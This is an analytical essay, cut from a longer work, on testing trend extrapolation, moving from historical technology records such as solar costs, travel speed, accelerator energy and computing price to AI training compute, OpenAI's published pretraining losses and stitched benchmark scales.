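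For forecasters, the most important question is whether a past trend that someone straightened by warping an axis stays straight afterwards. A commenter on Vaintrob's post raised this question and challenged Vaintrob to name a case where the line had not stayed straight. Only a record of past forecasts can answer it, and that record must account for people choosing the axis after seeing the data.

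### What survives if Lewis is right

Changing the scale preserves the order of scores, and so preserves any measure that depends only on order and dates. One of Anthropic's safety thresholds depends partly on whether progress has doubled, which, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the company takes to mean as much progress in one year as in two years at the normal rate. If the baseline is the four-year record above, a model that goes from 50% to 88% in one year has made two years' progress, whichever column of the table one uses. Comparing the sizes of the gains would give a different answer for each column, with a gain 1.7 times the normal one in percentage points and 3.7 times in odds.

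For scores above the highest on record, the forecaster has to extend the baseline, and the result again depends on the scale. A jump from 95% to 99% is about 1.7 years of progress if the baseline is linear in log-odds, but a quarter of a year if it is linear in percentages. The same paper fits its baselines to benchmark scores, which it describes as the only viable option for an objective measure of speed.

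Some rough comparisons of distance also remain valid. Lewis notes that people can confidently say the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, without being able to put a number on either gap. Ord points out that if a metric would reach infinity by some finite date, its logarithm would too, by the same date, so this conclusion holds across many scales. The claim that growth is faster than exponential may not hold after a change of scale, because a metric can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not.

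Forecasts of the metric itself also remain valid. Someone can predict when the time horizon will reach a month without deciding whether capability is proportional to it, and can check the prediction against METR's measurements. Lewis finds this defence "a bit too convenient", since forecasters usually choose a threshold, such as a one-month horizon, because they assume something important happens there. The metric's past trend is not evidence for that assumption.

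For questions about AI's effects, Lewis would rather forecast specific quantities, such as security incidents or the price of insurance against them. For AI as a whole, Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, because people already measure economic value in money. Revenue has a true zero, has stable units once corrected for inflation, and has been recorded for every generation of models. But it cannot grow without limit. An EA Forum reader who liked revenue as a metric noted that, if its trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the economic output of the rest of the world in about three years.

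## Testing extrapolation on the past, and what older technologies show

A metric can have all five of these properties and still be hard to forecast. The most direct check is to make the forecast that someone could have made at a past date and score it on what came later. Forecasters often report how closely a curve fits the data it came from instead, which is an easier test because a curve with enough adjustable parameters will fit almost any history. According to *Sigmoids behaving badly*, S-curves often fit past data impressively but forecast poorly unless the data cover both sides of the steepest point.

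### What a fair test has to fix

Before looking at any later data, the forecaster has to settle four things:

- The metric, including its units. Anyone testing forecasts of modem speed has to stay with modems, even after cable arrives.
- The data, as people knew them at the time. This rules out later corrections, and also rules out choosing technologies because they went on to succeed.
- The frontier rule, which decides whether a laboratory prototype counts or only a product on sale, and which date it gets.
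- The family of curves, and how many years of history to fit.

The forecaster then moves the date forward and repeats the exercise. For example, they use data up to 1990 to forecast every later year on record, then add the figure for 1991 and forecast again. A 20-year record yields 105 forecasts if each one uses the latest six data points. Those forecasts overlap, so one surprising year makes many of them inaccurate, and they provide much less evidence than 105 separate forecasts would.

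A test also needs a simple baseline to compare errors against. The usual one is "no change", which repeats the last known value. With the modem figures from earlier, a forecaster in 1994 who extended the growth rate since 1991 would have predicted 72,600 bits per second for 1998. The true figure was 56,000, so the forecast was 30% too high, while "no change" would have given 28,800, about half the true value. In 1998, extending the growth rate since 1991 would have given 390,000 for 2008, seven times the true figure, and "no change" would have been exactly right. A test with a single starting date can therefore favor either method, depending on the date chosen.

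### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran the most thorough test of this kind, on the unit costs of 53 technologies. Their model is a random walk with drift,

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. (Performance per dollar is the inverse of cost, so the same mathematics applies with the signs reversed.)

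A forecaster who fits a trend line expects costs to return to it after a bad year. In a random walk the shock is permanent, and progress resumes from wherever the bad year left costs. The forecast therefore starts at the latest data point and adds the average of the last m yearly changes for each year ahead. That average is the total change over the window divided by m, so it depends only on the window's first and last points.

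The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive in each of the τ years ahead, and their variances add up to K²τ. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m changes, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying a wrong drift by τ years multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives a forecast error variance of

K²(τ + τ²/m).

With five past changes and a forecast five years ahead, the bracket is 5 + 25/5 = 10, so the typical error is √10 × K, or about 3.2K. With 20 past changes, the bracket is 5 + 25/20 = 6.25, and the typical error falls to 2.5K. The table gives the typical error, in multiples of K, for other cases.

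| Years ahead (τ) | 5 past changes | 20 past changes | Unlimited history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 4.5 |

Fifteen extra years of data cut the five-year forecast error by only about a fifth, and no amount of data brings it below 2.2K. A longer record helps much more with a 20-year forecast, because a small error in the growth rate compounds over more years.

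The cost of solar panels fell by about 0.10 a year on the natural-log scale, with a K of 0.15, so the expected fall over five years is 0.50, or 39%. A forecast based on five past changes has a typical error of 0.47, nearly as large as the expected fall. The error is larger in practice because the forecaster must also estimate K. Allowing for that, the typical error is 4.5 times the estimated K with five past changes and 2.6 times with 20.

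Farmer and Lafond tested this formula on cost records from a Santa Fe Institute database and a few other sources. The technologies ranged from transistors and DNA sequencing to acrylic fibre and Japanese beer. For each technology, they made forecasts from every possible year, using the latest five changes and forecasting as far ahead as the record allowed, up to 20 years. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated K for that technology so that they could pool errors across technologies.

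The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large throughout, probably because shocks are not independent and a good year tends to follow another good year. When the researchers added a correlation parameter, set at 0.63 for every technology, the formula matched the errors at nearly all horizons. For five years ahead, the corrected formula gives about 4.0K with five past changes and 3.3K with 20. However, they chose 0.63 to fit these same errors, and the estimates from individual technologies averaged only about 0.25.

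They also found that errors kept shrinking as the window grew from four changes to 16, as one would expect if each technology's rate of progress were fairly stable. The errors include the effects of trend breaks, which were not large or common enough to make old data useless. Beyond 11 years there was some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast, although few records are long enough to test this well.

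Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. K would be about 0.10 for a technology whose log cost falls by 0.1 a year, and 0.40 for one whose log cost falls by 0.5 a year. With 20 past changes, the uncorrected five-year error equals about 2.4 years of progress for the slow technology and 2.0 years for the fast one. Forecasts of a fast-moving metric should therefore have much larger errors in the metric's value than forecasts of a slow one, but similar errors in dates.

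### Which technologies have records

Farmer and Lafond selected their data mainly by availability, and people rarely record costs year after year for technologies that failed. They started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their complete records. This broke one of the rules above, because a forecaster at the time would not have had the complete records. The 13 include crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 0.13 a year on the log scale.

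The filter is reasonable for studying how predictable improving technologies are, but it makes the method look safer than it is to someone who doesn't yet know whether improvement will continue. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with a random half of the technologies removed, so the result doesn't depend on a small group of them. Repeating the analysis cannot correct for the absence of technologies that the filter removed or that never had a record.

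They consider their results a lower bound on the achievable accuracy, because many of the units were poor measures of progress. For example, television sets improved greatly in quality, but the data recorded only their price.

They also forecast future solar prices. Starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013, they expected costs to keep falling at about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their formula gives a median of about $0.27 for 2024 and a 95% range from about $0.06 to $1.28, all in 2013 dollars. Chinese factories were selling panels for around $0.10 in late 2024, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars. That is far below the median but inside the range, which is wide enough that a single technology's price should usually fall within it.

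Cost can also be extrapolated from production instead of time. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods on past data. In the vast majority of cases, their errors had the same sign and a similar size. Production tends to grow exponentially, so the two methods give nearly the same forecasts, and their agreement is only weak evidence for either.

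### A baseline that beat the smooth curves

Costs averaged over a year move fairly smoothly, but record performance often stays flat for long stretches and then jumps, as Sood and Tellis found in 2005. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) built a forecasting method on this pattern, called Step And Wait (SAW). One part of the model estimates the size of the next jump, and the other estimates how long it will take to arrive. Both use the technology's own record and typical values for other technologies, so the forecast for a technology with only two or three past jumps also draws on data from the others.

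They tested SAW on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, monitors and car batteries. They defined the frontier as the best performance of any product on sale. They held out the last five years, up to 2009, and fitted every method to the earlier data. The other methods included an exponential curve, which represents both Moore's law and Kryder's law, its equivalent for hard drives. They also included three S-curves, the logistic, Bass and Gompertz. The researchers shifted these curves to pass through the last known point, which generally made them more accurate. Two further models, Gupta and Tobit II, allow irregular jumps.

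| Method | Median error (log scale) |
|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 |
| No change | 0.24 |
| Gupta | 0.26 |
| Logistic | 0.27 |
| Bass | 0.28 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 |
| Tobit II | 0.41 |
| Exponential | 0.45 |

SAW came first, but the second row matters more for forecasters in general, because assuming no improvement for five years beat every smooth curve. Adding information such as a technology's age and number of rivals cut SAW's median error to 0.13 and the exponential's to 0.30, but the exponential still did worse than assuming no change.

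Median errors don't show how a method performs on the technologies that would matter most to a planner. For LED lighting, all eight models that Sood and colleagues compared technology by technology were off by at least a factor of three on average, and SAW was off by a factor of four. Because most technologies do not improve in most five-year periods, a method can have a low typical error and still fail on the one that is about to take over the market.

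The test is also small, with 25 forecasts that nearly all cover the same few years, and SAW's designers ran it. SAW was the best method for ten of the 25 technologies, and a user would have done better on the other 15 with a different method, if they had known which one to pick.

Farmer and Lafond found exponential extrapolation useful, while Sood and colleagues found it less accurate than forecasting no change. Part of the difference comes from the metrics and methods. Sood and colleagues tracked records, which stay flat between products, and fitted an exponential to the whole history. Farmer and Lafond tracked yearly average costs, which change most years, and used a random walk based on recent changes. They also filtered out the technologies for which a forecast of no change would have been hard to beat.

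Each of these 25 records also follows a single technology. In an envelope, one technology may jump while another is flat, so the envelope should have fewer flat stretches than the individual records. A "no change" forecast should therefore be easier to beat on an envelope, but a forecaster still has to test this.

No fixed doubling time held across technologies. Moore's law, in its popular 18-month version, implies growth of 0.46 a year on the log scale. Only wireless data transfer, at 0.60, exceeded that rate, and only fibre optics, at 0.44, came close to it. Under Kryder's law, magnetic storage doubles every 13 months, but in these data it took 28 months.

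### Guessing the ceiling too early

Fitting a whole S-curve brings a different error, which is that it tends to underestimate the ceiling. Wagenvoort generated 10,000 artificial S-curves with a known ceiling and random noise, then showed a standard fitting method only the early part of each. When only the first 5% of the rise was visible, the median estimate was 0.4 times the true ceiling. The method also put the steepest point about three years too early. The bias faded only after 30 to 40% of the rise had happened.

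The method assumed the right curve and the right kind of noise, so the error did not come from using the wrong model, as most errors of this kind do. The estimated growth rate was about right. Early data leave the ceiling uncertain, as the pair of near-identical S-curves showed earlier, and the fitted ceiling tends to be too low. Nonlinear least squares, a second common method, had a better median estimate, at 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling.

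Wagenvoort proposes a correction. The forecaster simulates many curves using the estimated growth rate and noise, measures what fraction of the true ceiling the fits recover, and divides the original estimate by that fraction. On simulated data with little noise, this brought the median estimate back to the true value. Applied to solar power, it gave about 9,000 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, against 6,699 in the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario. Wagenvoort rightly offers this only as an illustration, because the real solar data were about five times as noisy as the main simulations, and the correction worked less well even at twice the simulations' noise.

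These results concern adoption, such as the share of new cars that are electric, which has a natural ceiling that performance may not have. Still, they explain why forecasters who fit an S-curve to a young technology often predict a plateau that doesn't happen.

A related approach assumes that a new technology will follow the same shape of curve as older ones. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, use 120 historical technologies to forecast that solar power will supply between 18 and 290 trillion kilowatt-hours a year worldwide in 2050 (a 90% range), with a median of about 85. Even with that many technologies, the upper end of the range is 16 times the lower end. The data include only technologies that completed an S-curve, so they leave out any that stalled early. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical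 transitions*, argues that such curves make good benchmarks, but that careless use makes a messy, contested process look inevitable.

### Three envelopes: the speed of travel

All of this concerns single technologies or narrow categories. Records of true envelopes are rarer, and three of the best known ended very differently.

In 1961 G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and writer, published a curve of the highest speed that people had reached, from horses and trains to aircraft and rockets. It bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so speed was growing faster than exponentially. Stine's extension of the curve became almost vertical around 1982, which would have meant near-infinite speed.

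The simplest curve with this shape is C/(1982 − t), which doubles each time the time left until 1982 halves. It is not Stine's own formula, but it shows how such a forecast behaves. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth at about 17,500 miles per hour in April 1961. The curve through that point gives about 28,700 miles per hour for May 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at 24,791. The forecast would have been only 16% too high after eight years, and many people would have said the trend was holding. By the start of 1981, the curve gives about 362,000 miles per hour. Nobody had beaten Apollo 10's speed, so that forecast was almost 15 times too high, while a forecast of no change had been exactly right for more than a decade.

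The speed of light is a known limit that should have ruled out the last part of the curve in advance, but the trend broke much earlier, at less than 0.004% of that speed. No successor to the chemical rocket has carried people, and after the Moon landings no government wanted to pay for faster trips. The uncrewed probe Helios 2 reached about 157,000 miles per hour relative to the Sun in 1976, but a forecaster who switched to that figure would be changing the metric after seeing the result.

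### Accelerator energy

Particle accelerators push protons or electrons to high energies so that physicists can study their collisions. In the 1950s, M. Stanley Livingston, who had helped Ernest Lawrence build the first cyclotron, plotted the energy of these machines against time. Each type levelled off, and a new type took over. The highest energy reached by any type rose in close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 million electronvolts in 1932 to 33 billion at the Brookhaven laboratory in 1960, a tenfold gain every 6.2 years.

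Whether the line then continued depends on the units. A beam that hits a stationary target wastes most of its energy pushing the debris forward, which colliders avoid by firing two beams at each other. Physicists therefore plot a collider at the energy a single beam would need to produce an equally violent collision with a stationary proton. Fermilab's Tevatron collided beams of 0.9 trillion electronvolts in 1986, equivalent to about 1,700 trillion electronvolts on this scale.

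Extending the 1960 trend would have predicted about 520 trillion electronvolts for 1986, about a third of the equivalent energy reached but more than 500 times the actual beam energy. Converting to equivalent energy makes physical sense, because the energy of the collision determines which particles can appear. But a fair test would have to choose that conversion in 1960, before anyone knew how well colliders would perform.

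With the conversion, the trend lasted about 55 years, until the late 1980s. The Large Hadron Collider reached its highest energy so far in 2022, at about 57 times the Tevatron's equivalent energy, or a tenfold gain every 20 years. The old rate would have given about a 640,000-fold gain over the same period.

Physicists had designed a successor, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas. It would have had about 500 times the Tevatron's equivalent energy, enough to stay near the old trend into the early 2000s. The US Congress cancelled it in 1993, after its expected cost had more than doubled to about $11 billion. In this case the envelope flattened because nobody would pay for the next machine, which fits Ayres's figures on the rising cost of each petroleum process.

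### Computation per dollar

Forecasters cite computing more often than any other case in favour of envelopes. People have built computers from relays (electromagnetic switches), then valves (vacuum tubes), then separate transistors, and finally chips that hold many transistors. The price of a calculation kept falling through every change.

The cost of computing fell unevenly. The Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical machine of 1944, did about three additions a second. Less than two years later, ENIAC, which used valves, did about 5,000. Each machine cost a few hundred thousand dollars. The economist William Nordhaus found in 2007 that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War. A forecaster who extended the pre-war trend would have been far too cautious, so extrapolating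 an envelope can underestimate progress as well as overestimate it.

Farmer and Lafond cite this work as evidence that long computing records grow faster than exponentially, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less. The inventor Ray Kurzweil treated the same acceleration as a law. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil put the doubling time for computation per dollar at three years early in the twentieth century, then two, and one by 2001, and extended the curve through future technologies. One forecast, specific enough to score, was that $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations a second, Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain, in about 2023.

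Inflation had turned $1,000 into roughly $1,700 by then, about the price of a leading graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090. The card does about 83 thousand billion calculations a second in standard 32-bit arithmetic, or about 1.3 million billion at the lower precision that many AI programs use. The forecast was therefore about 240 times too high at standard precision and 15 times too high at the lower precision. Epoch AI found that graphics chips doubled their computation per dollar about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, hardware at this price would reach Kurzweil's figure some 10 to 20 years late.

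A forecast of no change would have done far worse. In 2001, $1,000 bought about a billion calculations a second, so that forecast would have been too low by a factor of 80,000 to 1.3 million.

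## Training compute and pretraining loss as the metric

AI developers can afford larger training runs every year, partly because computation is getting cheaper. Many forecasters extrapolate the size of those runs instead of the models' capabilities. Training compute has no fixed maximum, and its unit, the arithmetic operation, is the same in 2026 as it was in 2012. In *AI and compute* (2018), OpenAI names algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of AI progress, and says that only compute is easy to measure.

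OpenAI's researchers estimated training compute in two ways. If a paper described its model in enough detail, they worked out the operations per training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they estimated the total from the number of chips and the days of training, usually assuming that the chips ran at about a third of their top speed. For AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, the two methods gave about 4.7 × 10^17 and 5.0 × 10^17 operations. They aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three, which matters little for a quantity that had grown 300,000-fold.

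### What the 2018 trend predicted

That growth took five years, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI fitted a doubling time of 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It thought the trend could last several more years, but warned that past data cannot show how long a trend will continue. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware.

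Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long developers could afford the growth in training compute. AlphaGo Zero had probably cost about $10 million. Compute for the largest run was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, within about 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US economic output, within six. Even allowing for much cheaper specialised chips, Carey expected the trend to last ten years at most.

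The 3.4-month doubling ended far sooner. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10^23 operations in October 2017, and doubling that every 3.4 months gives about 9 × 10^28 by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25, so extrapolating the trend would have given a figure about 4,500 times too high. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) dates the break to about the time OpenAI published its analysis. By its count, the compute of the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the previous three years.

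Carey's upper limit held, but a lack of money did not stop the trend, since developers could have spent far more. The 2021 post estimates that GPT-3, released in 2020, cost between $5 million and $12 million, about as much as AlphaGo Zero.

A forecaster in 2012 would have made the opposite mistake. OpenAI extended its data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. At that rate, compute would have grown about sevenfold over the period in which it actually grew 300,000-fold. The growth rate changed sharply twice in under a decade, so extending the existing trend would have given a forecast far too low the first time and far too high the second.

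Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that compute grew quickly before about 2018 because machine-learning experiments were small compared with what existing hardware could run, so researchers could scale them up by using more chips. Beyond about 10^22 operations they needed large dedicated clusters, and growth slowed. OpenAI's account of the period fits this explanation, since most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips and large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI based its trend on a few years when researchers were catching up with the available hardware.

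### How the choice of models moves the growth rate

A growth rate calculated from two models depends heavily on the starting model. Training compute up to GPT-4 grew 5.3-fold a year measured from AlexNet, 2.4-fold from AlphaGo Zero and 4.5-fold from GPT-3. Epoch AI reduces this problem by fitting trends to many models, but it still has to decide which models to count, and its 2024 analysis reports growth rates for several selections.

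| Models counted | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold |
| Models among the ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold |
| The same, including two AlphaGo programs | Since 2018 | 3.3-fold |
| The same, excluding them | Since 2018 | 4.2-fold |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold |
| Language models among the ten largest | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0-fold |

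Over five years, the slowest of these rates multiplies compute by about 390 and the fastest by about 77,000. Epoch AI excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero because, unlike other modern systems, they spent most of their compute simulating games. That is reasonable, but a forecaster in 2018 would have had to make the same choice without knowing that language models would dominate the next few years. The 9.5-fold rate reflects another period of catching up. Language models started out much smaller than the largest AI systems, and their growth slowed around 2020, when they reached the same size.

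Epoch AI recommends a growth rate of four- to fivefold a year for training compute, and checks it by extrapolating from GPT-3 to later models. At fourfold a year, the largest model should have used about 10^25 operations by GPT-4's release and 4 × 10^25 by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. The two models' estimated totals are 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. But the data behind the growth rate already included both models, so this check is easier than a real forecast. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found 3.2-fold annual growth for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest, which puts GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 operations. The estimate for GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the top is more than eight times the bottom.

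The recommended rate has also matched later growth well. Extended from Gemini Ultra, it predicts a largest run of roughly 4.5 to 6.5 × 10^26 operations by July 2025. That month xAI released Grok 4, whose training run Epoch AI lists as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives fivefold growth a year for frontier language models in November 2026, a doubling every 5.2 months. The growth rate stays much the same whether Epoch AI counts the top 5, 10 or 15 models, and whether it starts in 2017, 2018 or 2019.

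Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but that contribution may soon end. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, frontier models will reach that length around 2027. Growth would then drop from fivefold to about threefold unless developers made up the difference by using more chips.

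### A good compute forecast can still miss capability

In 2024 Epoch AI called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities and attributed about two-thirds of language models' improvement over the previous decade to larger scale. Several developments have since weakened the link between compute and capabilities, and the growth rate of compute does not directly reflect any of them.

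Better data and methods get more out of each operation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of publicly known recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer model designs a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 model trained with that many operations using about 1/44 as many.

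Multiplying compute by an efficiency factor may not correct for this, because efficiency gains change with scale and Grok 4 used about 50 million times more operations than the models in this experiment. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that saves 10% at 10^20 operations but is four times as efficient at 10^25. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large models. They also think that new designs helped mainly by making bigger runs possible, a benefit their experiment could not measure.

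Developers also changed how they use compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, very large pretraining runs paused partly because even the richest companies ran short of chips, and partly because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Reasoning models also do more computation when they answer. Training compute excludes this, so a model that reasons for ten times longer can score higher with no change in the metric.

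Finally, companies no longer publish the numbers, and outside estimates could differ widely even when companies did publish technical details. Two estimates of the training compute for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, differed 40-fold, at 2.4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^22 operations. The larger assumed that DeepMind had trained 600 agents and the smaller assumed 12. OpenAI's 2018 trend was still roughly on track in 2019 if the larger estimate was right, but had stopped if the smaller one was. In *Old/New*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 and warns that figures for recent and undisclosed models remain uncertain.

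In a rare disclosure, Kaplan reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, though compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If the training compute of the largest models had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4, it would have passed 10^26 operations around March 2024. So some of the most capable models of 2026 used less compute than that trend had reached two years earlier.

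This makes a compute forecast a poor guide to when a given capability will arrive, though it doesn't refute Epoch AI's trend, which follows the largest runs whether or not they produce the best models. The overestimates could also bias the trend. If every estimate were three times too high, the slope would not change. But if the early figures were right and only the latest were three times too high, a measured growth rate of fivefold a year over five years would really be fourfold.

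### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it measures what pretraining achieved, regardless of how many operations it took. A company can also publish its loss without revealing its training compute. Until November 2026, forecasters had little to extrapolate because the leading companies rarely shared their losses. Pachocki then released the losses of the models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. All were measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which had been kept out of the training data.

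overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises the main numbers: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. In terms of probability, the typical chance that the model gave to the correct next token (the geometric average) rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 models' losses, leaving out one internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute, would have suggested a slowdown. A forecaster who extended the slower rate at the end of 2025 would have expected a loss of about 0.88 in late 2026. OpenAI had reached 0.76 by then, a difference equal to more than five years of progress at the old rate.

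The slower line averages a drop and a long flat stretch. The fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone equals 3.6 years of decline at 0.022 a year. Loss fell with GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, but thezvi notes that GPT-5.5, from 2026, had a similar loss. A plot of only the lowest loss so far would show very little change between those two models, and then a drop even steeper than the one in METR's fit.

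The steeper line covers only nine months of releases from one company, so a single unusual model could change its slope considerably. It also cannot stay straight for long, because loss cannot fall below zero, and a decline of 0.156 a year from 0.76 would reach zero in about five years. The decline must level off before then, because variable names and comments in code are not fully predictable.

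Loss per token depends on how text is split into tokens. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. Suppose the same file came to 1,000 tokens under the old method and 950 under the new one. A model that predicted the whole file equally well under both would go from a loss of 0.910 per token to 0.958. That change is eight times the measured difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small, and Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely.

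Loss also depends on the training data, because a model trained on more text like the test sample will predict it better. Patel and Han could not compare their models by loss because they had trained them on different datasets. OpenAI's sample is code, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one thing developers adjust to improve pretraining. Loss on code could therefore fall partly because that share rose.

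Even a perfect measurement of pretraining loss gives little information about gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates the examples in Kaplan's article, including four OpenAI models. Kaplan calls the capability index AECI, and its scores are close to those on Epoch AI's scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
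| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss by a wide margin but ranks third in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But when OpenAI published its chart, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki has now predicted that further transformative capabilities will appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

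Pachocki also wants companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to pause at each limit until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that developers could change the measured loss through their training set-up or test format, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning. Such limits would make a plateau in loss hard for forecasters to interpret, because loss would stop falling by agreement while capability might keep rising.

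### A new trend or a late arrival

The steep line might continue or become steeper if AI systems are now speeding up pretraining research. In *gw's Shortform*, a set of LessWrong posts, gw (2026) gives a simpler explanation for the steepness, that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, OpenAI produced a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The timing matches the bend in METR's chart. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which left time for one or two more large runs, given outside estimates of three to four months each. gw treats this explanation as the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

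On this reading, OpenAI's record resembles an envelope in which one successor technology arrived late without delaying later ones. In the earlier worked example, such an envelope rose 6.6-fold during the two years of recovery, compared with 2.5-fold in an average two years. A forecaster who fitted a line to the recovery alone would have predicted far too much growth, much as OpenAI did when it drew its compute trend through the years before 2018.

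gw's account explains when the bend happened, but it gives no estimate of how large the backlog was. Several more months of rapid progress would therefore not count strongly against it. OpenAI's loss is also one company's curve and not an envelope for the industry, which would follow whichever company was ahead. Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the companies' curves but not their levels. If several companies' curves bent at the same date, one company's stalled project could not be the whole explanation. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to show how much of the recent fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

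When a model should enter Pachocki's window depends on which part of the record the forecaster extends. Starting from 0.76, a model would get there in about five months at the rate since February 2026. A straight line between the first and last points in the record, which averages the stall with the recovery, falls by about 0.06 a year and would get there in about a year. At the rate before 2026, it would take nearly three years.

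## Stitched benchmark scales

Unlike pretraining loss, benchmark scores reflect every stage of training, but each benchmark saturates within a few years. Stitching, the method behind the ECI, extends the scale with a harder test once models get nearly everything right on an easier one.

A stitched scale is close to an envelope curve, with tests in place of technologies. The main difference is that Stine's trains and rockets were all measured in miles per hour, whereas researchers have to estimate how scores on two tests relate by using the results of AI models that took both.

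### Capability, difficulty and slope

Ho and colleagues use the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1. C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A larger D shifts the benchmark's S-curve towards more capable models, and a larger α makes the curve steeper. The formula contains neither dates nor training compute, so if capability rises in a straight line over time, the line is not something the researchers assumed.

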